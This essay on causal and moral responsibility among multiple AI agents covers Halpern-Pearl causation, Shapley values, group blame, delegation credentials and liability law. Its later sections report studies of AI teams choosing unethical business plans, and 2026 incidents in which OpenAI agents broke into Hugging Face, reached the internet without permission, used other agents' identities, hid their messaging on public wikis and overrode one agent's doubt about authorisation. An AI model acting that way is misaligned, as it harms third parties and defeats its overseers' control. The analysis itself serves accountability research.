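In Saturday's outage, by contrast, undoing any one of the three agents' changes would have kept the site running. But each change was reasonable when the agent made it, so there is no incorrect action to replace with a correct one. An engineer who applied the earliest-step rule anyway would blame B for cutting the hosting bill, which the head of finance had asked it to do. The engineers can work out how the three changes combined, but to divide responsibility among the agents, they need a measure that doesn't depend on finding a single culprit.

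## Dividing responsibility when several agents contributed

Lawyers often test whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. By this but-for test, all three agents' changes caused Saturday's outage on the ticket site.

This result isn't enough to decide who deserves blame. An agent's causal contribution depends only on how its act affected the outcome, but moral blame also depends on what the agent knew, what else it could have done, and whether it is the kind of thing that can deserve blame. A, for example, may not have known that C had lowered the limit on database connections.

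### When either error would have been enough

Suppose agents A and B each install a faulty update at the same moment, and either update would have crashed the site on its own. Removing just one update would not have prevented the crash, so neither passes the but-for test, although the two agents plainly caused the crash together.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an account of actual causation that handles such cases. Roughly, an act is a cause if the harm would have depended on it after some change to the other circumstances. If B hadn't installed its update, the crash would have depended on A's, so A's update is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's.

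Halpern and Pearl's account needs a restriction, or it would count acts that had no effect. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this in *Responsibility and Blame* with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's never hits it. Billy's throw didn't break the bottle, but it would seem to count as a cause without the restriction, because the breaking would have depended on it if Suzy hadn't thrown. The account therefore requires the act to produce the harm even when we set the events between them back to what actually happened. Suzy's throw meets this condition, but Billy's doesn't, because his throw can't have broken the bottle if we hold fixed the fact that his rock never hit it.

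Which agents count as causes depends on how much detail the investigator has. If two children throw rocks at the same bottle and the model of the event includes only who threw, both count as causes. Similarly, if agent A's update crashed a site a second before agent B's took effect, an investigator without exact times in the log couldn't tell that B's update didn't contribute to the crash.

### How close each act came to being decisive

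Chockler and Halpern use this account to define a numerical degree of responsibility. An act that caused the harm has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on that act alone. An act that isn't a cause has degree 0.

Suppose three agents review every change to the ticket site by majority vote, and they approve a change that deletes customers' orders. If the vote was 2–1, either approver could have stopped the change by voting no, without any other vote changing first. So k is 0 and each approver has a degree of responsibility of 1. The agent that voted no has degree 0. If the vote was 3–0, one approver has to switch before another's vote can change the result, so k is 1 and each agent has degree 1/2. If the vote was 11–0 among eleven agents, five others have to switch first, so k is 5 and each agent has degree 1/6.

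These degrees add up to 2 after the 2–1 vote and to 1.5 after the 3–0 vote, so a company couldn't use them directly as shares of a repair bill.

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, add up to a fixed total. To calculate them, we add the agents' votes one at a time, in every possible order, and credit the agent whose vote completes the majority. After the 3–0 vote, that is always the agent who comes second. Each agent comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. After the 2–1 vote, each approver gets 1/2 and the dissenter gets 0.

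The same methods apply to agents that write and check each other's work. If a writer puts a false number in a concert listing and a checker approves it, the number is published only because both made an error. With the two faulty updates, either error is enough on its own.

| What happened | Passes the but-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad change approved 2–1 | Each approver | 1 for each approver | 1/2 for each approver |
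| Bad change approved 3–0 | Nobody | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Writer and checker must both err | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Either of two errors is enough | Neither | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Saturday's outage | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |

The but-for test and the degree of responsibility give different results for the writer and checker than for the agents with the faulty updates, while each agent's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases. The difference matters for repairs because correcting either the writer or the checker would have prevented the false listing, but preventing the crash required correcting both updates.

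In other cases the Shapley value is more informative. Suppose agent A has two votes, three other agents have one each, and a change needs three votes. All four approve a bad change. Each agent's approval becomes decisive only if at least one other agent switches its vote, so all four have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But A completes the majority in half of the possible voting orders and each of the others in a sixth, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/6. The degree of responsibility does not reflect A's greater power because it depends only on the smallest number of other agents that must switch before an agent's vote becomes decisive.

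In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) defend the Shapley value as a way of dividing a group's blame. It is the only method that meets their three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total, and they must not depend on the agents' names. An agent's share must also be at least as large in one situation as in another if the agent contributes at least as much to every possible group in the first. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge an objection by the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that collective responsibility can't always be divided. Cooper compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients rather than in fixed amounts from each.

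Someone who accepts Cooper's objection can still use the degree of responsibility, because it doesn't divide responsibility among the agents. It also fits people's judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment with a group game in which players counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people assigned responsibility better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far off each player's count was.

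Either measure requires knowing what would have happened if agents had acted differently. Calculating the Shapley value for ten agents involves 1,024 possible groups, and an investigator may need to rerun the events several times with each group.

### Acts that depend on earlier acts

Votes cast at the same moment are a simple case. Agents usually respond to earlier events, so changing an early act can change the later ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) examines how this affects measures of responsibility.

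In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin uses the first, but would have used the second if the water hadn't already contained poison. Removing the first act alone wouldn't save the victim. Two acts would have to change, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once has degree 1, so the assassin who is more determined to kill has half the degree of responsibility.

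Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by not counting the agent's own further acts among the other changes needed. Both assassins then have a degree of responsibility of 1. A software agent that restores its harmful change whenever someone removes it is like the persistent assassin, and under the original measure its persistence would lower its degree.

In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. A later version of Halpern and Pearl's account counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard couldn't have changed the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition counts only the assassin's act as a cause.

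They tested the definitions on teams of two simple agents in Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. Correcting the problems they had identified changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. In one drawn game, under their definition, 19 combinations of causes and circumstances could have turned the draw into a win. Which agent bore more responsibility depended on how the measure weighted these combinations.

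An investigator therefore has to choose a measure of responsibility, and the choice can change the result. These experiments also relied on complete knowledge of the agents' decision rules and of the chance events in each game. A follow-up, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), reduces the computation needed to search for causes, but nobody can write down a large language model's decision rule as they can for a simple card-playing agent.

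### What the agents knew and could have done

Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of them has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. If each marksman thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

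Suppose that on Saturday, A thought there was a 5% chance that the database couldn't handle ten servers. If A's increase would have had a degree of responsibility of 1 in that case and caused no outage otherwise, A's degree of blame is 0.05. But if A is judged by what it would have known after checking the connection limit, its degree of blame is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern's formula works with either set of beliefs, so someone has to decide which checks A could reasonably have been expected to make.

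A group can also cause a harm that none of its members expected to be able to prevent. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too. Each fisherman's individual blame is almost zero because none of them thought holding back would save the fish, even though the group clearly destroyed the fishery.

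Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with what the group could have achieved by coordinating:

group blame = reduction in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N.

N sets how much weight the cost gets, and the group's blame is the highest value over all the ways it could have coordinated. Suppose the best option was a system of fines that would have cut the chance of collapse from 100% to 20%, at an extra cost of 25 when N is 100. The group's blame is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the fishermen are all alike, the Shapley value gives each 0.006. If they had no common language and couldn't have coordinated at any reasonable cost, the group's blame would be close to zero.

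An agent can get some blame even if its own act was right. In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone wants passed, but five members vote no. Each member's blame depends on her beliefs about how the others might vote and how far social pressure might sway them. Under one set of beliefs, a member who voted no gets blame of 0.073 if switching her vote would have cost her 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, presumably because she could have put pressure on the others. Likewise, a reviewing agent that votes against a bad change might share some blame if it could easily have warned the other reviewers.

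In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov (2018) holds that a group is to blame only if it could have prevented the outcome, knew that it could, and knew how. By this standard, agents that didn't know they were sharing a server would not be to blame for a clash, even if they could have prevented it by messaging one another.

### Whether an outcome can be nobody's responsibility

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described a similar problem in government and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued for judging each official's own causal contribution and will, and rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever was at the top or blaming everyone collectively.

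Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts that she described it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. A company whose agents caused an outage could use at least three of these as excuses at once, by pointing to the number of agents, the unpredictability of language models and the agents' own decisions.

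Philosophers disagree about whether an outcome with many contributors can leave no one responsible, which they call a responsibility void, or whether the responsibility is only hard to find. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome only if the person can plan and tell right from wrong, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable way to make that contribution less likely.

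Their example of a void is a coordination failure in which two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each chooses between two equally likely places, and they choose differently. Both contributed to the missed meeting, but neither had an option that made it less likely, so neither is responsible for it. The ticket company's two coding agents were in much the same position on Monday if each chose a bug at random. But the engineer who gave them the task could have prevented the collision by assigning one bug to each, so a void among the agents needn't extend to everyone involved.

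A more disputed example comes from voting. Suppose the ticket company releases an update only if it is tested, secure and affordable, and three agents vote separately on whether it meets each requirement.

| | Tested? | Secure? | Affordable? | Would release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **C** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

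Each requirement gets a majority, so the company releases an update that all three agents would have rejected. This is an example of the discursive dilemma. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that nobody in such a group is responsible for the result, since everyone opposed it. As Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps*, each voter can point out that their votes were consistent with opposing it.

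Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, considered such conclusions hasty. They held that a voter who foresaw the result could have voted no on a requirement even while believing that the update met it. The responsibility void appears only if honesty rules out such a vote. Duijf and Van De Putte, in *The problem of no hands*, report that philosophers have reached no consensus.

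For AI agents, Pettit's position looks stronger. A company doesn't want a reviewing agent to report that an update is insecure when it believes the update is secure, even to stop a bad release. If honest reporting is the only acceptable option, the agents can't prevent such a release. But whoever designed the procedure could have added a vote on the release itself, so there is again someone outside the group to hold responsible.

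In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees take voids, outcomes for which no one is responsible, more seriously than they had before, because their earlier arguments apply mainly to committees. They prove that unless one person can force any outcome, a procedure must sometimes leave a void or fragment responsibility, making different people responsible for different features of the result. For example, a hiring committee is tied between Alice and Ben, who are theorists, and Charlie, who isn't, and the tie-break selects Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the new hire being a theorist but not for his being a man, while the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for his being a man but not for his being a theorist. Braham and van Hees think we should accept fragmentation, since voids could let negligent managers escape responsibility.

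The proof concerns people, who can normally tell right from wrong. Whether AI agents can is a separate dispute. If no AI agent can, then none is morally responsible for an outcome, however much it helped cause it, and either people are responsible or no one is.

### Teams that behaved worse than a single agent

People in a group sometimes act less responsibly because each assumes that someone else will deal with a problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found similar behaviour in teams of AI agents.

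One study compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal competed with an ethical one. In ten, the agents acted as consultants and wrote proposals for clients in situations based on real enforcement actions by US agencies. In the other two, they wrote software that recommended news articles or decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. A panel of language models scored the proposals for ethics, using criteria adapted from the published principles for Claude models. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

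With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on the business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. For example, a bank asked how to earn more from loans and mentioned that poorer households and some minority groups were its most profitable customers. A single agent refused to target them and proposed products that would help customers build credit. A team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them loans designed for repeated refinancing. It also proposed paperwork to defend the plan to regulators.

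Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored high on ethics, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores between the single agents' proposals and the teams'. People who didn't know which system had written a proposal also rated the teams' work as less ethical, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Only one person rated each of the 74 proposals in this check, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

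Shen and colleagues suggest several causes. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks and often left out the ethical constraints. Some agents raised concerns by email, but others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers often approved the work after only running the existing tests. Each agent may also have assumed ethics was someone else's job, which Shen and colleagues compare to diffusion of responsibility.

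The transcripts show the behaviour but can't establish that explanation, because the experiment never varied how responsible each agent believed it was. One test would keep the division of work but tell every agent that it alone is responsible for the final product. Another would give every agent the full instructions. If only the second change closed the gap, missing information would be the better explanation.

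The failure in one of the software runs looks more like a result of missing information. One agent on a team wrote documentation promising to limit misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Of the top 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent in the same run. Sorting articles this way would make sense for a list for fact-checkers to review, so the agent that wrote the ranking code may have misunderstood what the list was for.

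The ignored emails don't fit diffusion of responsibility well either. The agents that raised concerns did take responsibility, but the team could work around them. When an agent working alone objects, the work stops, but a team can continue as long as enough of its members are willing.

Results for different team sizes are inconclusive. Diffusion of responsibility should get worse as a team grows, and in the software tasks, ethics scores for the newer Opus 4.5 did fall as the number of agents rose from one to eight. But larger teams also divide the work more finely, so either diffusion of responsibility or the finer division of work would explain the fall. Among 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents, how the team was organised made little difference.

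The gap also depends on the model. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on a 0-to-1 ethics scale.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Shen and colleagues found no consistent ethical gap between teams and single agents for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Dividing work among agents therefore doesn't always make them less ethical. An earlier version of the study was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and changing "are" to "can be" made the title more accurate.

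Being in a group can also change how agents behave, even when they don't divide any work. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can strengthen their biases, create new ones or reverse their individual preferences. These effects don't grow in proportion to group size. Such influence could account for some of the difference between a team and a single agent, and Shen and colleagues' experiment can't separate it from the effects of dividing the work.

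Even if agents behave as though responsibility were divided, each may still have full causal responsibility. In one of the news runs, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without comment. If either agent could have stopped the strategy by acting differently, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, like the writer and the checker. Adding a reviewer gave the team another chance to prevent the harm but didn't reduce the first agent's responsibility.

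## Establishing whose agent acted and who answers for it

An AI agent can't pay for the damage it causes, even if its degree of responsibility is 1. Someone has to connect the agent to a person or company that can pay, and that connection gets weaker each time one agent hands work to another.

### A booking that passes through three agents

Suppose Lena, who plans events at the ticket company, asks agent A to book a hall for 12 March. She allows a deposit of up to €4,000 and wants it to be refundable. A starts a helper agent, which negotiates with the hall's agent. The hall's agent offers a booking with a non-refundable deposit of €4,000, and the helper accepts. A week later the band cancels, and the company loses its deposit.

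| Handover | Identity | Permission | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena to A | A logs in through a shared company account, so Lena's name drops out | The account can pay up to €50,000, far more than Lena allowed | Lena's request stays in a chat, separate from the booking |
| A to the helper | The helper uses the same login and looks like A | A's summary leaves out "refundable" | The software deletes the helper's trace when it finishes |
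| Helper to the hall's agent | The hall sees only the company's name | The hall can't tell what Lena allowed | Each company has its own log and its own booking number |

The hall has what looks like a valid booking, and Lena can show that she asked for something else. To find out where "refundable" disappeared, an investigator needs the message that A sent to the helper, which neither Lena nor the hall saw.

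### What identifiers, signatures and logs can prove

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 rather than the type of aircraft. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identity binding as a separate tool, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person. Without this link, the hall could use an identifier to distinguish the helper from A, but not to find out who pays.

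An agent can also give a false identifier, so the hall needs a way to check it. With a digital signature, the holder of a secret key computes a number from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number against the message. The check fails if even a single character of the message has changed. Lena could sign a statement that A may book a hall for 12 March with a refundable deposit of up to €4,000. A would sign a similar statement for the helper, and the helper would show both statements to the hall.

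Each permission has to lie within the one before it:

Lena's permission ⊇ A's permission ⊇ the helper's permission.

If A's statement allows any deposit up to €4,000, the hall's software can compare that statement with Lena's and reject a non-refundable booking. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes credentials of this kind. The credentials build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

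Token Exchange, a 2020 standard that extends OAuth, already separates delegation from impersonation. Under impersonation, the helper's credential names only Lena, so the hall can't tell the helper from Lena. Under delegation, the credential names Lena as the person represented and the helper as the current actor. It can also list earlier actors such as A, but under the standard, services should not use that list to decide what to allow. The hall could record that A passed Lena's job to the helper, but wouldn't check whether A had the right to do so.

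The third tool is a shared log. Each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would alter every later fingerprint. If the hall and the ticket company both keep copies, neither can change past entries unnoticed.

| Tool | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier linked to an owner | Which person or company registered the agent | Whether the agent using the identifier is the registered one |
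| Signed delegation | That the holder of a key approved these exact terms | Whether someone stole the key, and whether the agent kept to the terms |
| Shared log | That nobody has altered or reordered the entries | Whether the entries were true, and what nobody entered |

Signatures are least reliable when an agent disguises its work, which is when an investigator needs them most. If the agent signs with another agent's key, the signature identifies the wrong agent. Some agents in Anthropic's migration experiment disguised their work in a similar way, by using other agents' identities. Software also can't check some conditions. It can check whether a deposit is refundable, but not whether Lena's audience would like the hall.

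These tools are mature, but standards bodies are still working out how to combine them, so companies don't yet have a settled method to follow. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on applying existing standards to the agents that companies run. The institute asked for advice on how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them, and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly change.

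### Who can open the logs

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

If the ticket company had run all three agents in the booking, its engineers could have read every message and stopped any agent without anyone's permission, though they would have been investigating their own employer. Outsiders would have depended on what the company chose to show them, unless a court or regulator could have compelled it to show more.

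Suppose the ticket company and the hall both belong to a booking exchange with common rules. The exchange could match the two booking numbers and read the messages between the companies, but only the ticket company would have A's message to the helper. A company whose records reveal its own mistake has a reason to delay handing them over, so the rules would have to specify in advance which records members must keep and who may demand them.

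On the open internet, the hall might not even know whom to ask. Whoever has some of the evidence must then investigate, such as the owner of the damaged website, the cloud company that rented out the servers, or volunteers who compare public posts. Only a state can force the others to cooperate, and the agents may have operated in several states. Two incidents in 2026 tested how well this works.

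### Hugging Face and an attacker without a name

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its systems in mid-July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company's own AI agents reconstructed the timeline within hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company knew that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model they ran on. It reported the incident to the police but could not name a suspect.

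Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agents did, but the link to their owner was in OpenAI's records. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate its own agents, which had been taking a cybersecurity test. It connected them to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed on 21 July that its models were the source (OpenAI, 2026). A later update added that the models had used four accounts on four other services.

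OpenAI could have made the connection sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of this activity. Because OpenAI alone governed the agents, it had access to all the evidence, but the evidence didn't reach the people who needed it.

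OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own and described the episode as a warning about dangerous actions "that no human directed". No human directed the attack, but OpenAI had set up the test and decided which safeguards to leave out. During the attack, one agent paused because it doubted that it was authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An investigator who traced that order would find only another agent, even though OpenAI had set both agents running.

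It is less clear how far outsiders could check the company's account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the laboratories for future access and so have a reason not to press too hard.

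The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about reported limits on the audit. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general requested details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, which, unlike METR's visit, doesn't require the company's invitation.

### The wiki that had to wait for a name

DseWiki is a little-used German site about programming that anyone can edit. Willison dates the agents' first post there to 24 May 2026, and a moderator began deleting their posts on 2 June. The agents made around 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, using the site to pass messages to one another. Nearly all the activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July.

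Outside researchers found the posts in late August, and on 4 September Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that the agents were OpenAI's. The researchers had inferred this from several clues. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 self-given names, but the number of agents can't be inferred from that. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies.

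The timing was better evidence. Nolan reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected with OpenAI. Someone at OpenAI who visited only out of curiosity couldn't have stopped the agents. Together the clues made a strong circumstantial case, which OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, 104 days after the first post.

Two sources told Seetharaman and Satter that some people at OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. Others said that legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation, but OpenAI denied this. In a public statement described in Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over wiki sites and said that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It didn't explain when it had learned of the incident.

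Nolan notes that no US law required OpenAI to tell the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that California's frontier AI law did not require the company to tell the public about the Hugging Face attack. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki, but did not confirm when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

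Other sites besides DseWiki were affected. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) draws on six groups of independent investigators. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers found some of the sites by searching for odd names and phrases that the agents reused. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that agents had made unapproved edits on its wikis and that their traffic might have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying only that it "believe[s]" OpenAI ran the agents.

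### Who is liable under current law

US law reserves the term "agent" for persons, so a software agent isn't one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If these rules governed Lena's booking, her company would probably have to honour it.

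A Canadian case supports the same conclusion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Responsibility is harder to assign when no contract covers the harm. In California, the victim usually has to show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A user might ask for something careless, a deployer (the company that runs the agent) might give it too much access, and a developer might release a model with a known fault. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue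 that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault.

Laws that require intent leave another gap. The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who knowingly or intentionally gain access without authorisation. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company can be liable under the Act when an autonomous agent breaks in. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes holding the people and companies behind an AI system to objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for intentions in the software.

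The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, but a developer can also be liable if its faulty model makes another company's product defective. An online platform that looks to consumers like the seller can be liable in limited circumstances. The directive does not cover a company that only uses an agent unless the company has substantially modified the product, so claims against it depend on contract and national law.

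### Two apps and one set of photographs

Suppose Nora keeps her family photos in an app made by company P and pays company Q for an app that backs them up. Each app has an agent that frees up storage. P's agent checks with Q's that a backup exists, and Q's agent checks with P's that the originals exist. Both correctly answer yes. P's agent then deletes the originals, and Q's deletes the backup. A specialist recovers the photos for €3,000.

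If both apps reached the EU market after 9 December, Nora could rely on the new directive. It covers the loss of data not used for professional purposes, and it requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the one at issue. A court could find both apps defective because neither agent made sure that the copy it relied on would stay in place. Nora could then claim the full €3,000 from either company, which could seek a contribution from the other. If a court ordered P to disclose relevant evidence, such as its agent's log, and P refused, the court would presume that P's app was defective.

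A professional photographer who lost work files in the same way could not claim compensation for them under the directive. She would have to rely on her contracts with P and Q or on national law.

In California, Nora would have to show that the companies were careless. She would also have to persuade the court that losing files is property damage, because negligence law offers little protection against purely financial loss. P and Q might point to terms of service that limit their liability. If she won and the jury assigned 70% of the fault to P and 30% to Q, each company would be liable for her whole economic loss, so Q would have to pay all of it if P were bankrupt. Each would owe only its own share of any damages for distress, which for Q would be 30%.

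Suppose instead that only one copy existed, that both agents had carelessly been given access to it, and that nobody can tell from the logs which one deleted it. Californian courts can apply *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. Section 830 of the German Civil Code similarly makes each participant responsible when nobody can establish which one caused the damage. Such rules can make up for a lack of proof about who caused the damage, but the victim still has to know whom to sue, and in June the moderator of DseWiki had no confirmed name.

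### For and against making every owner pay

Under negligence law, a victim can get no compensation even when everyone knows which agents caused the harm. In Saturday's outage at the ticket company, each agent's change was reasonable. If the companies behind such agents had also set them up with reasonable care, nobody would owe the customers anything. Under strict liability, the companies would owe the customers compensation even if they hadn't been careless.

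Strict liability would also give companies a reason to consider how many agents they run. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may engage in a risky activity too much. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents as well. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for strict liability for harms from advanced AI, partly because victims can rarely prove that a developer overlooked a specific precaution.

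The case for strict liability gets weaker when several companies share the loss. Suppose only P could have prevented the loss of Nora's photos, with a check that costs €2,000 for each €3,000 loss it prevents. The check is worth its cost, but if P and Q split every loss equally whatever they did, it would save P only €1,500, so P would not use it. Under a negligence rule that treated only P as careless, P would face the full €3,000 and would pay for the check. A court could get the same result under strict liability by making P reimburse Q, but it would then have to examine how careful each company had been, which strict liability was meant to avoid.

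P and Q might solve this with a contract in which Q pays part of the cost of the check. That works in a federated setting, where companies know whose agents theirs will meet, but agents that meet by chance on the open internet have no such contract.

Joint liability makes it easier for a victim like Nora to recover the money, since she needs to find only one company that can pay. But it is harsh on a company that played only a small part in the harm. If Q were 10% at fault and P were bankrupt, Q would still owe the whole economic loss. Large companies might respond by refusing to let their agents deal with those of small or new firms, or by demanding proof of insurance first.

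A reasonable compromise would be to make the companies jointly liable to the victim and then divide the cost between them according to how much each could have done to prevent the harm. The EU directive comes close to this for defective products, but it doesn't cover businesses' losses. The European Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025, so each member state's own law still governs harm from an agent that isn't a defective product.

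### What it would cost to identify every agent

All of these rules work better when agents carry reliable identifiers, but identifiers can also compromise the privacy of people who have harmed nobody. If Nora's agent used the same identifier to book a clinic, consult a lawyer and contact a political party, anyone who could compare the three logs would learn a lot about her.

Her agent could use a different identifier for each service, so that the clinic and the lawyer could no longer match their records. One trusted body could link the identifiers to her under a court order. But that body would hold a list of everyone's agents, and a hacker or a government might get hold of it.

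Shared logs raise a similar problem. European data protection law often gives people a right to have their data erased, but nobody can remove a patient's name from a log that can't be altered. Companies can instead keep each message private and put only its fingerprint in the shared log. The fingerprint would later confirm whether a message was genuine. It couldn't recover a message that its owner had deleted, though a court might hold the deletion against the owner.

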